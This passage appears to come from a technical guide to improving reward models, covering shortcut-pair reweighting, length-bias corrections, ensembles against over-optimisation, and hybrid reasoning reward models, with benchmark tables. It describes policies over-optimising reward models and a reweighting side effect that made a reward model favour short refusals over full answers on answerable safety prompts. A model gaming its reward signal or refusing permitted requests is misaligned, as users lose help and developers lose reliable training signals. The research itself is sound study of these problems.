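Modifying the loss does not always help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several public reward models derived from the same 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. Every version with a modified loss averaged lower than the original across seven tests, though one was only 0.2 points behind. They caution that this result covers a single family of models.

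### Reducing the influence of shortcuts

Another way to improve ranking is to give less weight to training pairs that encourage shortcuts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, identify these pairs while the reward model is training. They rewrite the preferred response to remove features such as formatting or padding, keep its content, and measure how much the margin changes. The pair's sensitivity s is the average change, plus a penalty if the preferred response now scores below the other one. Its weight in the loss is then

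weight = max( 0.1, 1 − s )

If removing the formatting lowers the margin from 2.0 to 1.6, s is 0.4 and the pair keeps 60% of its weight. If the margin instead falls to −0.5, the weight drops to the minimum of 10%.

The weights have to be updated as the reward model learns. Calculating sensitivity only once, before training, gave 66.4% accuracy on RM-Bench, lower than the 69.0% from ordinary training. Updating it throughout training gave 73.1%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivity is a poor predictor of which pairs will cause them.

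*Patterning in Practice* chooses the weights differently, by estimating how each training pair affects performance on a test. It starts with a trained reward model and samples many slightly different versions of its parameters. If the loss on a training pair and the loss on RM-Bench's hard comparisons tend to rise and fall together, giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on hard comparisons. This relationship is the pair's susceptibility:

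susceptibility = −Cov( loss on the test, loss on the pair − average training loss )

The method calculates a susceptibility for every pair and each part of the test, then solves for weights that should lower the loss on hard comparisons and raise it on easy ones. In the main experiment, about 5% of the 74,508 pairs received negative weights. The researchers reversed the labels on those pairs and retrained the model.

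This table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training. A preference for long, formatted responses raises accuracy on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and lowers it on the hard ones.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaCF, 4 billion parameters | −0.2 | +3.8 | +8.7 | +2.6 |
| DynaCF, 8 billion parameters | +0.1 | +1.4 | +4.6 | +0.1 |
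| Susceptibility weights, three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |
| Susceptibility weights, fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | −4.3 |

For best-of-n selection from one policy, the normal comparisons are probably the most relevant, because the responses tend to be similar in style. DynaCF modestly improved accuracy on these comparisons. Susceptibility weighting hardly changed it, so the method mostly made fewer errors on hard comparisons but more on easy ones. The gains from susceptibility weighting may also be overstated, because RM-Bench supplied the targets and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

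The weights also had a side effect. On safety prompts that the model should answer, they reduced accuracy on easy comparisons from 96% to 52%. In these comparisons, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is often a short refusal, so a reward model that has learned to penalize length can score the refusal higher. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal. They confirmed this with another training run and used the finding to design the fifteen-target version.

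### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A correction can remove a bias from test results and still make the trained policy worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models, with a penalty for every token in the response. They repeated the training four times at each penalty strength.

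| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made the policy's answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Confidence and trivia accuracy did not change when the policy was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already favour confident answers. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that helps the policy reach the right answer, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

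They also re-examined a published correction that estimates the score expected at each length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score, pooled across prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the models ended up favouring shorter responses. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whether that had been for long or short responses.

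Lamparth and colleagues prove that a score on a fixed test set cannot by itself show whether a correction succeeded or moved the problem elsewhere. In their proof, changing only the starting policy is enough to turn a successful correction into a harmful one, even with the same reward model, correction and test data. None of 30 published studies of such corrections reported enough evidence to rule this out.

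One recommendation is to use the corrected reward model in best-of-n sampling or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, and then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs. This can still miss a bias that nobody thought to measure.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response. If their scores differ, at least one is wrong, so a developer can treat the scores with caution. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained five reward models on the same data, but with the examples in a different order and different random starting values for the scoring layer. It tested three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

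Suppose four members of a five-model ensemble score a response 2 and the fifth scores it 7, while all five score another response 2.5. The first response has the higher average (3 against 2.5). Taking the lowest score instead puts the second response ahead, by 2.5 to 2. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts the second response ahead, because it reduces the first response's score to 1 and leaves the second's at 2.5.

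In experiments that used a larger reward model as the gold reward, the two cautious methods prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples. They still prevented it when 25% of the training labels were wrong, but simple averaging did not. With wrong labels, the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

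An ensemble of reward models can't correct errors that every member makes. If five models have all learned from the same data to overrate confident answers, even the lowest of their scores will be too high, and the variance among the scores may be small.

The same limit applies to ranking. If each of k reward models has a correlation r with true quality, and their scores have a correlation c with each other, the correlation of their average with quality is

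r · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)·c) )

Averaging the scores of five reward models with r = 0.15 each gives an r of about 0.16 if their scores correlate at 0.8, and 0.19 if they correlate at 0.5. It would reach 0.32 only if their errors were independent. So training several copies of a weak reward model on the same data is unlikely to improve its ranking much. Combining models with different base models or training data would probably help more.

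### Reasoning before scoring

In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared generative reward models, which give written judgements, with standard (scalar) reward models, using the same 4-billion-parameter base model and training data. They also trained hybrids that write an assessment of all the responses and pass it to a scalar model for scoring.

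| Type of reward model | Held-out data from the training sources (Kendall's tau) | RM-Bench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.72 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Written judgement, no further training | 0.53 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Written judgement, trained | 0.61 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Hybrid, parts trained with separate goals | 0.76 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| Hybrid, parts trained with a shared goal | 0.76 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

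The scalar model was better than the written judgements on data like its training set, but it lost that advantage on RM-Bench. Training made the written judgements slightly worse on PPE correctness. The hybrids did best overall. In the hybrid in the last row, the part that writes the assessment earns a higher reward when the scalar part gives the correct ranking a higher probability. This reward added only 0.2 to 1.1 points on the two outside tests, and each model was trained only once. Most of the hybrids' benefit therefore seems to come from combining the two parts.

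Some of the gain may come from comparing responses rather than from reasoning. The models that wrote assessments received all the candidate responses together, while the scalar model scored each one separately.

Lee and colleagues also used the reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. In comparisons judged by a language model, the policy trained with the best hybrid beat the one trained with the scalar model 58.5% of the time, after adjusting for length. It beat the policy trained with written judgements only 51.5% of the time.

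The main drawback of written judgements is that they take more computation. According to Wang and colleagues, a scalar score takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a written judgement can take hundreds of tokens. Picking the best of 16 responses by comparing two at a time takes at least 15 judgements, or 4,500 tokens per prompt if each judgement is 300 tokens long.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reduces compute by reasoning only when a quick judgement is uncertain. Its model first predicts the better of two responses with a single token. If the two options have similar probabilities and the model puts too much probability on irrelevant tokens, it writes out its reasoning before deciding. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) takes a similar approach.

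| Version with 8 billion parameters | Average accuracy on three tests |
|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 77.6% |
| Always reasons | 84.2% |
| Reasons when uncertain | 84.3% |

A reward model that reasoned only when uncertain used 22.5% fewer tokens than one that always reasoned, with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, a harder test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The most difficult comparisons between a policy's outputs may therefore still take almost as many tokens.

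Reasoning can partly make up for having less training data. This reasoning model trained on 20,000 examples, while a scalar Skywork model built on the same base model, Qwen3-8B, trained on 26 million pairs. The Skywork model averaged 83.2% on the same three tests. The reasoning model did better on RM-Bench (87.9% against 82.6%) and slightly worse on the other two.

How a model learns to reason also affects how well it ranks outputs. Wang and colleagues' model scored 88.1% on RewardBench when trained to reproduce annotators' written explanations, and 90.0% when trained just to name the better response. Newer models instead learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards assessments that lead to correct judgements. The R-Align experiments showed that this still doesn't guarantee sound reasons.

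### What to check first at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2

A team should check the labels before changing the model, by having two people independently rate the same sample of responses, with several responses per prompt. If their ratings have a within-prompt correlation of only 0.1, a measured correlation of 0.15 between the reward model's scores and the ratings corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.47. The reward model may then be much better than it looks, and the team should first make the ratings more reliable. The results from *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggest giving annotators clear criteria and fact-checking tools, since asking them to look again without either achieved little.

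The team should also read some training examples exactly as the reward model receives them. *Patterning in Practice* found that the two examples in 2,504 of its 77,012 pairs had become identical because the software cut off the text before the responses began. A reward model can't learn anything from such pairs, regardless of how they are labeled.

The next check is the split between training and test data. If prompts appear in both, the true correlation on new prompts may be close to zero. Once the split is clean, the four combinations that Hong and colleagues used can help locate the problem:

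| Where accuracy falls | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Only on new prompts | Too few or too narrow prompts | Label more prompts |
| Only on responses from new language models | Reliance on familiar writing styles | Label responses from the current policy |
| Everywhere outside the training pairs | Memorisation or noisy labels | Train for fewer passes and recheck the labels |

The team should then calculate the correlation within prompts. If that is zero while the pooled correlation is 0.15, the reward model can't rank responses to the same prompt. Training on pairs from the same prompt, or subtracting each prompt's average rating before training with squared error, would focus learning on the differences between those responses.

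A simple length baseline comes next. The team can rank the same responses by length alone, both longest first and shortest first, and compare the result with the reward model's ranking. A partial correlation estimates what the reward model adds once length is taken into account:

partial correlation = (r_sq − r_sl · r_ql) / √( (1 − r_sl²)(1 − r_ql²) )

Here s is the score, q is quality and l is length, all measured within prompts. Suppose score and quality correlate at 0.15, score and length at 0.6, and quality and length at 0.2. The partial correlation between score and quality, controlling for length, is only 0.04, so the score adds almost no information about quality beyond what length provides. A small model trained on many surface features would be a stronger baseline than length alone. Lee and colleagues used models of this kind, with 220 features for each text, to find and discard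 training pairs that were too easy to predict without understanding the responses.

It makes sense to pay for more data or a stronger base model only after these checks. To see whether more data would help, the team can train on a quarter, half and all of the existing pairs. If accuracy on new prompts is still rising, more pairs of the same quality will probably raise it further. If it has levelled off, a different base model may help more. Skywork models trained on the same 26 million pairs averaged 70.9% over seven tests when built on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, 79.3% on Qwen3 with 8 billion, and 85.8% on Llama with 8 billion.

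An easier test is to run a strong public reward model, or a language model that reasons before judging, on the team's own held-out set. If that model reaches a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the labels contain signal that the team's model missed, and the public model may be a better starting point. If it also gets about 0.15, the cause is more likely to be noisy ratings or a kind of quality that general-purpose models have not learned to recognise. Ratings from more experts would help distinguish between these two causes.
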